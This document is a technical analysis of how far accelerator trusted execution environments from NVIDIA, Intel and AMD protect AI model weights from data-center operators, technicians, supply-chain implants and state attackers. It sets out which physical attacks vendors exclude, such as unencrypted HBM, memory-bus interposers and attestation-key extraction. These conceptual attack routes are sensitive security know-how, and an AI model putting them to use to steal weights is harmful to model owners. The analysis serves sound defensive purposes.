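# Physical and insider attackers outside the threat model of accelerator trusted execution environments

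## Model weights, trusted execution environments and the security levels

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Even an operator who can install the operating system, restart the machine and log in as administrator cannot read or change the code and data inside it. Confidential computing means running sensitive work in a TEE after the hardware has given signed proof that the TEE is genuine and correctly set up. For years, commercial TEEs ran only on CPUs. NVIDIA extended confidential computing to data-center GPUs in July 2023 with the Hopper generation (H100, H200), and continued it in Blackwell (B200, B300) and Vera Rubin. In principle, a company can now run an AI model on another party's computers without giving that party access to the model.

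The limits of accelerator trusted execution environments matter to companies that train expensive models and want to serve them from data centers they do not run. The operator of such a data center employs the technicians, controls the doors and can take a server to a workbench. NVIDIA designed its protections against the operator's software and simple devices on a cable or bus, but it leaves sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. A model's exposure to those attacks depends on where it is at each moment, what form it is in, and who holds the key to it.

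### What there is to steal

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The American research organization RAND (2024), in its report on securing model weights, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the file avoids that expense. The thief still needs computers to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, but may be able to work it out from the file. The thief can then use the model without monitoring or restrictions, and the owner cannot recall the copy.

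Encrypting the file protects the weights in storage, but not while the model is running. To produce each token, the accelerator multiplies the numbers that represent the text so far by the weights, layer after layer. With ordinary encryption, multiplying by the encrypted weights would not give usable results. There are ways of computing on encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for a model of this size. So at some point during inference, the running of a trained model, the weights have to exist unencrypted somewhere in hardware that the operator possesses. Confidential computing tries to make that place as small and as hard to reach as possible.

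### Attestation and the release of the key

The weights arrive at the operator's site as an encrypted file. The operator may keep the file on its own disks, since the decryption key stays elsewhere, on a server called a key broker. For the arrangement to protect the owner from the operator, the owner, or someone the owner trusts, has to control that broker. The broker gives up the key only to a machine that proves what it is, and the proof is called attestation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed how it works on an H100 by instrumenting NVIDIA's drivers and intercepting the certificates and reports:

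1. When NVIDIA makes the chip, it burns a secret into fuses on the silicon. This device identity key is different for every GPU and never changes, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. NVIDIA signs a certificate for the matching public key, which ties the chip to NVIDIA's own root certificate.
2. When the GPU starts, permanent code in the chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware. The GPU then mixes its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, and uses the device identity key to certify it.
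3. The GPU compiles a report with 64 measurement records. Each contains a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of some piece of firmware or configuration. The GPU signs the report with the attestation key.
4. A verifier follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been withdrawn. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. Then it compares each fingerprint with a list of correct values that NVIDIA publishes. A single mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.

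The CPU also produces signed evidence about the virtual machine that will handle the weights, and the owner needs both. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how this evidence is used to obtain the model's decryption key. A software agent inside the virtual machine sends the evidence to the key broker, which passes it to an attestation service. The service checks it against the owner's policy and the known-good values, and may consult NVIDIA's or Intel's verification service. If everything matches, the broker issues a token. The agent presents the token when it requests the key, and the broker sends the key into the virtual machine.

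After attestation, the owner has a chain of signatures that leads back to a secret stored in the chip's fuses, but has never seen the machine. Anyone who extracted the attestation key could sign a report falsely stating that a machine with no protections is secure, and the broker would send that machine the key to the weights. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the exchange as typically a one-time event at startup, so a machine that passed on Monday may still be serving on Friday based on Monday's report, unless the owner requests a new one.

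### From the virtual machine to the GPU

The key arrives in a confidential virtual machine, which the CPU shields from the host with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Software in the virtual machine uses the key to decrypt the weights. Programs inside the virtual machine can then read the weights, but the CPU encrypts whatever it writes out to the server's memory chips, using a temporary key that it generates for that one virtual machine and does not expose. An administrator who dumps the memory or a technician who removes a memory module therefore gets ciphertext.

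The weights next cross the PCIe connection between CPU and GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so data passes through a shared area called a bounce buffer, which the host can also read. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the transfer is protected. At startup, the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware inside the GPU agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a common key even if an eavesdropper hears every message. The driver encrypts the weights with a session key and puts the ciphertext in the buffer. The GPU fetches it, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it. Each message also carries a counter value that both ends track, so an attacker who resends a recorded message gets an error.

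Gu and colleagues counted 32 session keys on an H100 for bulk transfers alone. Each of its eight copy engines has one key per direction for user programs and another pair for the kernel. The virtual machine and the GPU hold these keys, and the operator holds none. Outsiders still have to take much of this protection on trust, because the weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming layer, whose driver is closed-source. The researchers could watch the driver call encryption functions and match the keys it used, but they marked the security of that path as unknown. None of their findings exposed weights. On the paths they could inspect, payloads were encrypted but some control information around them was not, so a hostile host could follow which commands the driver was issuing.

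NVIDIA plans to replace the bounce buffer with encryption in the PCIe hardware. Two industry standards, TDISP and IDE, would let the GPU join the virtual machine's protected domain and read its memory directly, with every packet on the link encrypted. Both the CPU and the GPU must support them. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still described this as a future feature on Blackwell, and Gu and colleagues noted that NVIDIA's later driver release 590 supported only the bounce buffer on both generations. The Linux kernel first gained support for encrypted PCIe links in February 2026. With either method, the weights cross PCIe as ciphertext, under keys that only the two ends hold.

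### Inside the package

The weights are finally loaded into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the GPU die inside one sealed package. They stay there for as long as the model is serving, and on Hopper they are unencrypted. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) state in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that GPU confidential computing protects on-package memory by access control alone and "does not employ runtime memory encryption".

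The access control works like a firewall. The GPU sets aside most of its memory, around 90 percent in Gu and colleagues' example, as a protected region and blocks outside reads and writes. The only engines allowed to move data out encrypt it first. The GPU also hides most of its control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues tested this by acting as a malicious administrator and reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte register space, four bytes at a time, with protection off and then on. With protection on, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned values. Because NVIDIA does not document its registers, nobody outside the company can tell whether any of those positions matter.

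The firewall is a serious barrier to software attacks, but it does not stop someone who opens the package and probes the wires between the die and the memory stacks, because those wires lie behind it. The designers judged that attack too impractical to defend against. Leaving the memory unencrypted also keeps the GPU fast, since it can read its weights at full speed and encryption slows it mainly when data enters or leaves. In its own tests on a B300 with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, NVIDIA measured a throughput loss of 1.0 to 7.5 percent.

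Some of NVIDIA's pages suggest stronger protection. In its zero-trust article, NVIDIA refers to "memory-encrypted AI workloads" on Hopper and Blackwell, and on its product page for confidential computing it describes a customer whose model weights stay "encrypted throughout active inference". Memory is encrypted on the CPU side of the system, but an H100 does not encrypt its HBM.

The evidence for Blackwell is less direct. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the same process for both generations, in which data goes from the bounce buffer into protected GPU memory, where the GPU decrypts and authenticates it and then processes it. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) specify that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips sit outside the GPU's package, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory. The entry for the B200, which uses HBM, has no such line.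 NVIDIA probably encrypts memory that an attacker could reach on the board and relies on the package to protect the rest. This evidence strongly suggests, but does not confirm, that the B200's HBM is unencrypted.

It is less clear whether Vera Rubin encrypts its HBM. NVIDIA describes the NVL72 rack as a single security domain that covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them, and protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states". VentureBeat reported from the launch in January 2026 that the rack encrypts every bus. That could include the wires to the HBM, but neither description mentions HBM, and NVIDIA also uses "protects" for Hopper, where it means a firewall rather than encryption. Until NVIDIA documents otherwise, a cautious owner should assume that the weights are unencrypted in Rubin's HBM.

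### Between GPUs

Large models do not fit on one GPU, so operators split them across several and connect the GPUs with NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU-to-GPU link, often through switch chips on the same baseboard. In ordinary serving, each GPU keeps its own share of the weights and NVLink carries mostly intermediate results, but weights can also cross NVLink when software distributes or rearranges them.

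Hopper's multi-GPU mode, which NVIDIA calls Protected PCIe, gives all eight GPUs and four switches of a server to one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted, which Gu and colleagues say is for speed. Data therefore crosses the circuit board outside the GPU packages in the clear. A smaller weakness is that the mode cannot change its encryption keys during a session. NVIDIA concedes in its release notes that a sophisticated attacker with physical or administrator access could record ciphertext and try to break it or the key. To get new keys, an operator has to shut down the virtual machine and start it again.

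Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic. According to a reply in the developer-forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, dedicated cryptographic hardware in the link does this at close to full line speed. Software support came later than the hardware. In August 2025 the release notes still limited each confidential virtual machine on a B200 to one GPU, so NVLink encryption did not apply. NVIDIA's later performance article lists up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption on both the B200 and the B300.

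### Attacker classes and security levels

Whether an unencrypted HBM stack matters depends on who might attack it. The usual terms for classifying attackers come from RAND, which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which is the security a system needs to withstand the class with the same number.

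| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
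| OC5 | The most capable institutions, top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The SL5 Task Force, a group working out what the top security level would require in practice, describes the most capable attacker in the same terms, as about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion.

The classes are cumulative, so an OC5 operation can do everything an OC3 operation can. RAND defines each class by its stated resources and uses the names only as illustrations. A technician who takes a bribe is an insider and looks like OC3, but if a state recruited him and built his tools, the operation belongs in OC4 or OC5. An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation.

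The budgets also understate what a state can do, because they cover only one operation. A state that already has laboratories and trained staff pays only the extra cost of using them again. RAND makes this point about states' existing attack infrastructure in general, and it would also apply to a laboratory that opens chip packages.

To decide what each level should require, RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights, including direct physical access, penetrating physical hardware security, and bribery, and asked experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly carry out the attack. The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and about ordinary hacking. Their answers diverged widely on OC4 and OC5, and on physical access, supply chains and human spies, which matter most for a machine in someone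 else's building. But they broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal the weights in secret. That assumption may not hold when the machine is abroad. RAND warns that organizations will find their weights much harder to secure than the report implies if their host country's own intelligence service is willing to act against them.

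## What accelerator vendors promise and exclude

Hardware companies sort attacks by technique, whereas RAND sorts attackers by their resources. A company's list, called a threat model, separates the attacks a product should withstand from those it need not. If an in-scope attack succeeds, the product has a flaw and customers can expect a fix, but the vendor may do nothing about an out-of-scope attack because the product worked as intended. A model owner who wants protection from the people who run the data center therefore has to read these lists closely. A Hopper or Blackwell server has at least two, because NVIDIA's protections depend on a CPU from Intel or AMD.

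### Basic and sophisticated physical attacks

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) listed the attacks that NVIDIA covered and excluded when it introduced confidential computing on the H100. Nertney and Mandakolathur gave the same list for Hopper and Blackwell in August 2025. NVIDIA promises to resist software attacks, cryptographic attacks, the reinstallation of old software with known holes, the replay of old data, and "basic physical attacks". It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", and it excludes denial of service because an operator can always cut the power.

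Both papers explain "basic" through the design goal that interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR, the ordinary memory of a server's CPU, must not leak data or code. An interposer sits between two components, such as a memory module and its socket, and records or alters what passes. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that PCIe analyzers are common because engineers use them to debug new chips. Someone who attaches one to an H100 in confidential mode gets ciphertext.

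NVIDIA also blocked several methods that an attacker with physical access to the machine might try. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small second computer that gives technicians access to the rest of the machine. When a GPU is in confidential mode, the controller can read the card's general health and little else. The GPU also disables JTAG, a debugging port found on many chips. When an administrator switches confidential mode on or off, the GPU locks its memory until its firmware has erased the contents. Nertney presents this lock as a defense against cold-boot attacks, in which someone restarts a machine to read what the last user left in memory.

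Nertney and Mandakolathur don't define "sophisticated" or give an example of it. NVIDIA may be drawing the line at the surface of the package, so that an attack on a connector or circuit board is basic and an attack that requires opening the package is sophisticated. Or it may be grading attacks by skill and cost, in which case a sophisticated attack could become basic once somebody sells a kit for it. The PCIe and DDR examples fit both interpretations.

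Gu and colleagues draw the boundary of the H100's threat model at the package. In their account, the attacker can interpose on PCIe, load new firmware and move the GPU from one virtual machine to another, but cannot open the package. This is consistent with NVIDIA's decision to leave the HBM unencrypted, but the wording is the researchers' own, and it clarifies the scope for only one attack out of many.

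Several other attacks fall between using a PCIe analyzer and opening the package. One is eavesdropping on NVLink in a Hopper server. In 2023, Nertney named both PCIe and NVLink as connections an attacker might tap, and wrote that the GPU encrypts everything that enters or leaves it. In the corresponding passage from 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur mention only PCIe. They kept the sentence about encrypting everything, although the same paper describes Hopper's NVLink traffic as unencrypted. Probing that link is a bus attack in the ordinary sense, but NVIDIA does not put it on either list.

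An attacker can also remove the GPU itself. Gu and colleagues note that security researchers generally count this as denial of service. That is reasonable for the weights, because HBM loses its contents without power and the session keys disappear when the GPU resets. However, the device identity key stays in the chip's fuses. According to Nertney, NVIDIA destroys all other copies of this key during manufacture, so an attacker would have to extract it from the chip.

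A laboratory could attempt that without opening the package, either by briefly disturbing the supply voltage so that the security processor skips a check or by measuring the chip's power consumption while it signs. Both are standard techniques against security chips, and NVIDIA's lists include neither. The 2025 paper has a section on side-channel attacks, a category that includes power measurement, but the section covers the management controller, the debugging port and performance counters. A cautious owner should assume that NVIDIA excludes voltage and power attacks, since a vendor that had built defenses against them would probably advertise them.

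NVIDIA's shorter texts for customers omit the limits of the threat model. Its article on performance presents confidential computing as protection for model weights but doesn't mention physical access. Its *Secure AI Operations Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) gives six deployment tips, on matters such as drivers, memory size and the version of an encryption library, but none on locks, cameras or who may open the chassis.

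NVIDIA's white papers hint that it expects its hardware protections to be used at a site that is already guarded. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks as ways to physically secure machines, and add that the highest level of trust requires more than these. At a partner site, the operator posts the guards and vets the technicians, and the paper has no advice for an owner who distrusts the operator.

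### Memory that NVIDIA does not protect

NVIDIA's goal covers interposers on DDR memory, but in a Hopper or Blackwell server with an Intel or AMD CPU, the CPU encrypts that memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge that data in the virtual machine sits in host memory, secured "with facilities provided by the CPU vendors". Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP therefore determines whether an interposer on DDR can leak the weights or the key to them.

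Intel introduced TDX as protection against "most software-based attacks and many hardware-based attacks", and as a way for customers to avoid having to trust the cloud platform's operators. The hardware attacks it excludes became clearer in October 2025, after researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue extended an interposer attack from DDR4 memory to the newer DDR5. Intel responded on 28 October with *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement named after the attack. *TEE.fail* lists Intel's 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned, and states that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement".

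In its previous statement, about two interposer attacks on DDR4, Intel wrote that such attacks are outside the protection its memory encryption offers. It also accepted that they can reach the attestation keys of SGX, its older TEE for individual applications. A 2026 Intel document on memory protection describes a TDX mode with cryptographic integrity, but integrity checks detect changes to memory and don't stop an attacker who only reads it.

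AMD's threat model is older and more detailed. In its white paper on SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) trusted its own processor and the customer's virtual machine, and assumed that everything else might be malicious, including the host's startup firmware and any device plugged into the server. Among physical attacks, SEV-SNP can block an offline attack, in which somebody removes the memory chips and analyzes them elsewhere, but altering memory through the DDR bus while the virtual machine is running is out of scope.

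AMD's table of threats has rows for offline analysis and active corruption, but none for an attacker who listens to the bus of a running machine without changing anything. Elsewhere in the paper, AMD states that an attacker without the key cannot decipher data stored in memory, so a buyer in 2020 could reasonably have concluded that AMD protected against such eavesdropping.

In the DDR5 attack of 2025, the attacker eavesdropped on the memory bus. AMD responded with a bulletin, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published on the same day as Intel's announcement. AMD plans no mitigations "since physical vector attacks are out of scope", and cites the 2020 table as its authority. That wording is broader than the table's and, taken literally, would also exclude the cold-boot attack that AMD had said it could block. AMD probably did not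 mean to withdraw that protection, since the encryption still works on a memory module that has been removed from the machine. But owners who rely on AMD's wording now have two inconsistent statements of what is out of scope.

AMD drew a similar line in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a bulletin about a different attack on memory. Aliasing makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory, so that a write to one changes what the other contains. In the 2020 paper, AMD promised to stop a malicious hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, from doing this. When a privileged attacker with physical access to the motherboard does it, AMD considers the attack out of scope and plans no mitigation. The promise covers only attackers who work purely in software, although both attacks expose the victim's data in a similar way.

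Vendors sometimes patch vulnerabilities that they exclude from their threat models. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that could let someone run their own code on the security processor inside an AMD CPU. The attack requires physical access and AMD placed it outside the threat model, but the company still released firmware updates in December 2025 as an extra layer of defense. A firmware update costs AMD little, whereas changing how a memory controller encrypts data may well require a new chip, which could explain why AMD offered nothing against the interposer.

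These statements are in tension with how the companies recommend their products. *SEV-SNP Overview*, an AMD presentation by Singh, recommended the technology for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted" but limited its physical protection to offline attacks. Intel, as noted, offers to exclude the cloud operator from the parties a customer must trust. Both companies protect customers from an operator who logs in as administrator, but neither promises protection if that operator opens the server and puts an interposer under a memory module.

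NVIDIA's August 2025 list predates the Intel and AMD announcements by almost eleven weeks. When Intel and AMD restated their exclusions, NVIDIA's white paper still included the goal of stopping interposers on DDR. The exclusions also affect the GPU. The researchers quoted by SecurityWeek reported that their attack on the CPU also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because the GPU relies on the confidential virtual machine as its anchor of trust.

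An owner should therefore count an attack as covered only if every vendor whose part it touches covers it. NVIDIA designed its PCIe encryption to protect against interposers and commits to that protection. The makers of the encryption used on DDR have declined to make that commitment, so NVIDIA's goal adds no protection against an interposer there. This division of responsibility could change with Vera Rubin, where NVIDIA supplies both the CPUs and the GPUs and could no longer refer customers to another company for the protection of CPU memory.

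The SL5 Task Force writes in its draft that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. That matches AMD's bulletin and comes close to Intel's position on the memory bus, but it is broader than the exclusion in NVIDIA's text. An owner who took the sentence literally would disregard PCIe link encryption, even though it stops a technician with an analyzer.

None of these promises is a legal guarantee. NVIDIA gives no warranty that its white paper is accurate or complete. AMD asks readers to treat each description of SEV-SNP as a goal that it "strived to achieve". If an owner loses weights to an in-scope attack, any claim for compensation will depend on the owner's contracts with the vendor and the operator.

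### Accelerators from AMD, Google and Amazon

An owner cannot assume these statements apply to other accelerators. AMD's SEV-SNP paper concerns its CPUs and treats every PCI device as untrusted, including AMD's own Instinct accelerators. Under the 2020 design, a confidential virtual machine would have to encrypt private data before an accelerator could fetch it, and the accelerator could use that data only if it had a protected way to receive a key. A promise about the CPU does not cover weights once they are on the accelerator.

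Google and Amazon usually run the data centers that house the chips they design, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Amazon uses Nitro, a system of dedicated hardware and software in its servers, to separate customers' virtual machines from its own administrators. If Amazon made a promise about what technicians could do to a Trainium server, the promise would concern its own employees. NVIDIA's promises concern the employees of other companies, whom it neither hires nor supervises, so its protection has to come from the device.

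An owner of model weights therefore can't use NVIDIA's distinction between basic and sophisticated attacks to judge a TPU or a Trainium server. Before placing weights on one, the owner should ask for a written scope that separately addresses bus interposers, opened packages and the extraction of attestation keys. The scope should also specify whether the promise still applies when the chips are in a building that the designer does not run.

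### Four attackers

Vendors list attack techniques, but an owner has to consider the people who might use them, because one attacker can combine several. The four attackers who matter most at a partner site differ in their access to the machine, their time with it, their equipment, and their authority, meaning what they can order, permit or conceal.

A technician has permission to touch the machine. Technicians replace failed parts under a work order, so each visit lasts minutes or hours, though visits may recur for months. They can bring only what fits in a bag, such as a laptop, a PCIe analyzer, and perhaps an interposer for a memory socket. A technician acting alone cannot send a healthy server to a workbench or delete the camera footage, and has to explain any machine that went offline for no recorded reason.

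An operator with a hardware laboratory owns the machine and the building, employs the technicians and keeps the logs. It can leave a server on a bench for months and tell the model's owner that the machine broke down. It has full administrative control of the host, and its laboratory can open packages, probe circuits and disturb supply voltages. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD all built their products to stop the operator from reading a customer's data as an administrator, but all exclude at least some of what its laboratory could do from their threat models. The operator's main constraint is attestation, which it must pass or forge to obtain the decryption key for the model's weights.

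The attacker behind a supply-chain implant works at a factory, freight depot or repair shop. They may have the hardware for days or weeks, with professional tools and no data-center guards nearby, but it holds no model weights at that point. The implant must later operate without the attacker's help at a site where the attacker has no authority. It has to pass inspection, remain in place until the model is loaded, and get the data out.

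NVIDIA's threat list omits the supply chain. In both white papers, the company assures buyers that vendors' methods would reveal any meaningful modification during shipping. But the methods it lists, secure boot and attestation, check keys and firmware, and NVIDIA does not explain how they would reveal an extra component on a circuit board. AMD assumes that its own chip is trustworthy, so its threat model excludes chips altered during manufacture.

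A state intelligence service can recruit a technician, intercept a shipment, or compel an operator in its territory to cooperate and keep quiet. It can spend years on an attack, and it has its own laboratories and specialists in techniques that an ordinary operator would have to learn. In RAND's terms, its operations are OC4 or OC5. The vendors' scope lists do not mention legal compulsion, which is unsurprising because they list techniques. Legal compulsion means the owner cannot rely on the operator's honesty as a safeguard, because a court order can make an honest operator the attacker.

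For a server with NVIDIA GPUs, the vendors' promises apply to these attackers as follows. A vendor can cover some of an attacker's techniques and exclude others.

| Attacker | NVIDIA (Hopper and Blackwell) | Intel (TDX) | AMD (SEV-SNP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | Covered: PCIe interposers, management controller, debugging port. Unstated: NVLink probes on Hopper. | Excluded: memory-bus interposers. | Excluded: interposers on a running machine. Covered in 2020 but unclear since 2025: memory modules taken away for analysis. |
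| Operator with a hardware laboratory | Covered: administrator access, PCIe interposers. Excluded: "sophisticated" attacks. Unstated: key extraction without opening the package. | Covered: administrator access. Excluded: memory-bus interposers. Unstated: attacks on the CPU package. | Covered: administrator access. Excluded: physical attacks, in the wording of 2025. |
| Supply-chain implant | Covered: altered firmware. Unstated: altered chips and boards. | Excluded: an implanted memory-bus interposer. Unstated: other implants. | Excluded: an altered AMD processor, an implanted memory-bus interposer. Unstated: other implants. |
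| State intelligence service | Excluded: "sophisticated" attacks. Unstated: legal compulsion. | Excluded: memory-bus interposers. Unstated: legal compulsion. | Excluded: physical attacks, in the wording of 2025. Unstated: legal compulsion. |

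## The case for leaving physical attackers to the building's security

Chip companies can defend these exclusions as a division of labor in which the processor blocks software attacks and the building's guards and locks keep out physical attackers. Intel came close to this argument in its reply to the DDR4 interposer attacks, when it advised anyone who relies on a machine's attestation to understand how well that machine is physically protected. It also urged customers to secure their devices physically, SecurityWeek reported. The rest of the argument is spread across papers from chip makers and cloud providers.

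### Numbers and reach

Far more people can attack a server through software than through physical access. Anyone with an internet connection can probe a data center's network, and every customer who rents a virtual machine runs code on the provider's hardware. An attacker who finds a flaw in the hypervisor can use the same exploit on every server running that version, at no extra cost and from another country.

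A physical attacker has to get into a particular room and open a particular server. They need time alone with it and the skill to attach a device, such as an interposer, without crashing the machine. To attack a thousand servers, they would have to do this a thousand times and risk discovery each time. Blocking software attacks helps all of a processor company's customers, including banks and hospitals as well as AI developers. A defense against interposers would make every chip more expensive to stop an attack that few of those customers will ever face.

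This reasoning applies better to most data than to model weights. A bank spreads its records over many servers and changes them daily, so one compromised machine exposes only part of them. An AI company loads the same weights onto every server or group of servers that runs the model, so a thief needs to copy them only once. It therefore matters little that a physical attack does not spread by itself. The rarity of capable physical attackers also gives the owner little protection if one of them wants the model.

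### Why Intel dropped the integrity tree

Stronger protection for memory exists, and Intel used to sell it. Encryption hides what is in memory, but it does not show whether the contents are current. Someone with a device on the memory bus could record an encrypted line of memory, wait for the processor to overwrite it, and put the old version back. Early SGX, which ran on desktop and laptop chips, prevented this kind of replay with a structure known as an integrity tree:

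1. The processor keeps a counter for each line of protected memory, usually 64 bytes, and raises it at every write. With the line it stores a short authentication code that depends on both the contents and the counter.
2. Most counters sit in ordinary memory, where an attacker could also replace them with old ones. The processor therefore protects each group of eight with a counter one level up, and repeats this until the top level is small enough to keep on the chip.
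3. When the processor reads a line, it also fetches the counters above it and checks each level against the next. A replayed line fails the check because the attacker cannot reach the counters on the chip.

The first SGX programs guarded small things such as passwords and fingerprint data, so the integrity tree could be small. Then cloud customers began putting whole applications inside SGX. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, by Johnson, Makaram and colleagues at Intel (2021), describes two ways to make the tree cover more memory. Intel could store more counters on the chip, which increases coverage only in proportion, or add levels to the tree, each of which multiplies coverage by eight but requires more memory reads.

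According to Intel, the limit on protected memory rose from 256 megabytes on an earlier server platform to 512 gigabytes per processor after the company dropped the tree, a 2,048-fold increase. Keeping the tree at that size would have required either 2,048 times as many on-chip counters or four more levels. If each line of counters covers eight lines below it, the counters would also take up about a seventh as much space as the data, or some 73 gigabytes per processor.

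Johnson and colleagues consider the storage "onerous" and blame the extra reads for the slowdowns that earlier studies found in programs that used a lot of SGX memory. They don't quantify the slowdown, which makes the trade-off hard for an outsider to judge. They write that without the tree, encryption adds only a small delay to each memory access.

Intel switched to AES-XTS encryption and added checks against malicious software that have less overhead. A spare bit marks each line that belongs to SGX, and firmware tests at startup whether two protected addresses map to the same memory location. In their comparison, the engineers acknowledge that the new design lost protection against an attacker who physically alters or replays memory, and that it keeps data secret only from someone who sees the ciphertext once. AES-XTS always encrypts the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext,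 so someone who watches the bus long enough can learn which values recur.

Intel evidently did take physical attackers seriously where defending against them added little overhead. In a server with two processors, SGX data crosses an exposed link outside both packages, and Intel still gives that traffic full protection, with encryption, integrity and replay protection. The two ends of the link can count messages as they pass, so they don't need to store a counter for every line of memory.

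Intel has since found a middle ground, an integrity mode for SGX and TDX (Intel, 2026). The mode adds a code of 28 or 29 bits to each line of memory and stores it in space that server memory reserves for error correction. The code uses no extra bandwidth, but it leaves less room for error correction, which makes the server less reliable. It also doesn't stop replay, because an attacker can restore an old line together with its old code.

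| Memory protection | Attacker who reads the bus | Attacker who alters memory | Attacker who replays old contents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX, with integrity tree | Protected | Protected | Protected | Extra reads, memory and on-chip storage |
| Server SGX and standard TDX | Partly protected | Unprotected | Unprotected | A small delay |
| SGX or TDX with integrity codes | Partly protected | Partly protected | Unprotected | Weaker error correction |

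An integrity tree would probably slow a GPU more than a CPU, because the speed of HBM often limits how fast a model can answer, and any extra reads would directly slow its answers.

But the weights do not change while the model is serving. A replayed weight would be identical to the current one, so they need no counters that rise with every write. The weakness of AES-XTS also matters most for data that changes while an attacker watches. NVIDIA could therefore protect the weights in HBM fairly well by encrypting them without a tree, though this would need encryption circuits and add some delay. It already encrypts the external memory of the RTX PRO 6000, although HBM carries several times as much traffic. Intel's good reasons for giving up the tree don't explain why NVIDIA leaves HBM unencrypted.

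### Memory inside the package

NVIDIA's better argument for HBM is that it is hard to reach. An interposer fits into the socket of a DDR module, but HBM has no socket and is joined to the GPU die by very fine wiring. Each memory stack on an H100 has 1,024 data lines, compared with 64 on a standard DDR5 module, excluding error correction. To record the weights as they pass, an attacker would have to open the package without breaking the GPU and then tap many of those lines at full speed. If the operator has split the model over eight GPUs, opening one package yields only part of it.

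No technician will do this between two racks during a repair, so the package is a strong barrier against the people who walk through a data center every day. It is a weaker barrier against a laboratory that can practice on GPUs bought for the purpose, because the laboratory loses only a chip and some time with each failure.

The package also doesn't protect the CPU's memory modules, through which the key and the weights pass on their way to the GPU. An attacker will target those modules if they are easier to attack, however well the package protects the HBM.

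### Guards, logs and escorts

*Nitro System security in context*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes professional guards at the perimeter and entrances of its data centers who use video surveillance, biometric checks and intrusion detection. Staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice before reaching the data-center floor. Visitors must show identification and have an escort throughout. AWS grants access only to employees and contractors with a business need, withdraws it when the need ends, and logs and routinely audits every entry by its employees.

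AWS also commits to destroying old storage devices by methods from NIST 800-88, a US government guideline on erasing media. A device that has held customer data does not leave the company's control until AWS has securely decommissioned it.

These measures would stop most outsiders and make an attack riskier for a dishonest technician. An interposer attack takes preparation, and a technician who keeps returning to the same server leaves a record of visits that someone may question. The provider pays for this security once and spreads the cost over all its customers. A chip maker could reasonably say that guards are a cheaper defense against a rare attack than a redesigned memory controller in every server.

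The rules, though, are meant to let the technician in. AWS promises escorts for visitors but does not say that a second person accompanies its own staff. An entry log records that someone was in the room, but not what they did to a memory socket. The commitment on destruction covers storage devices, whereas a GPU is a processor, and a discarded one still carries its identity key in its fuses. An owner of model weights would want AWS to say whether it applies the same rule to accelerators.

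### What the outside reviewers examined

Cloud providers also limit what their own administrators can do. AWS launched Nitro in 2017 as a system without operator access. It says that nobody can log in to a Nitro server or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine, and that staff can do maintenance only through a small set of logged commands that cannot reach customer data. AWS has also written these controls into its service terms, so they are part of its contract with customers.

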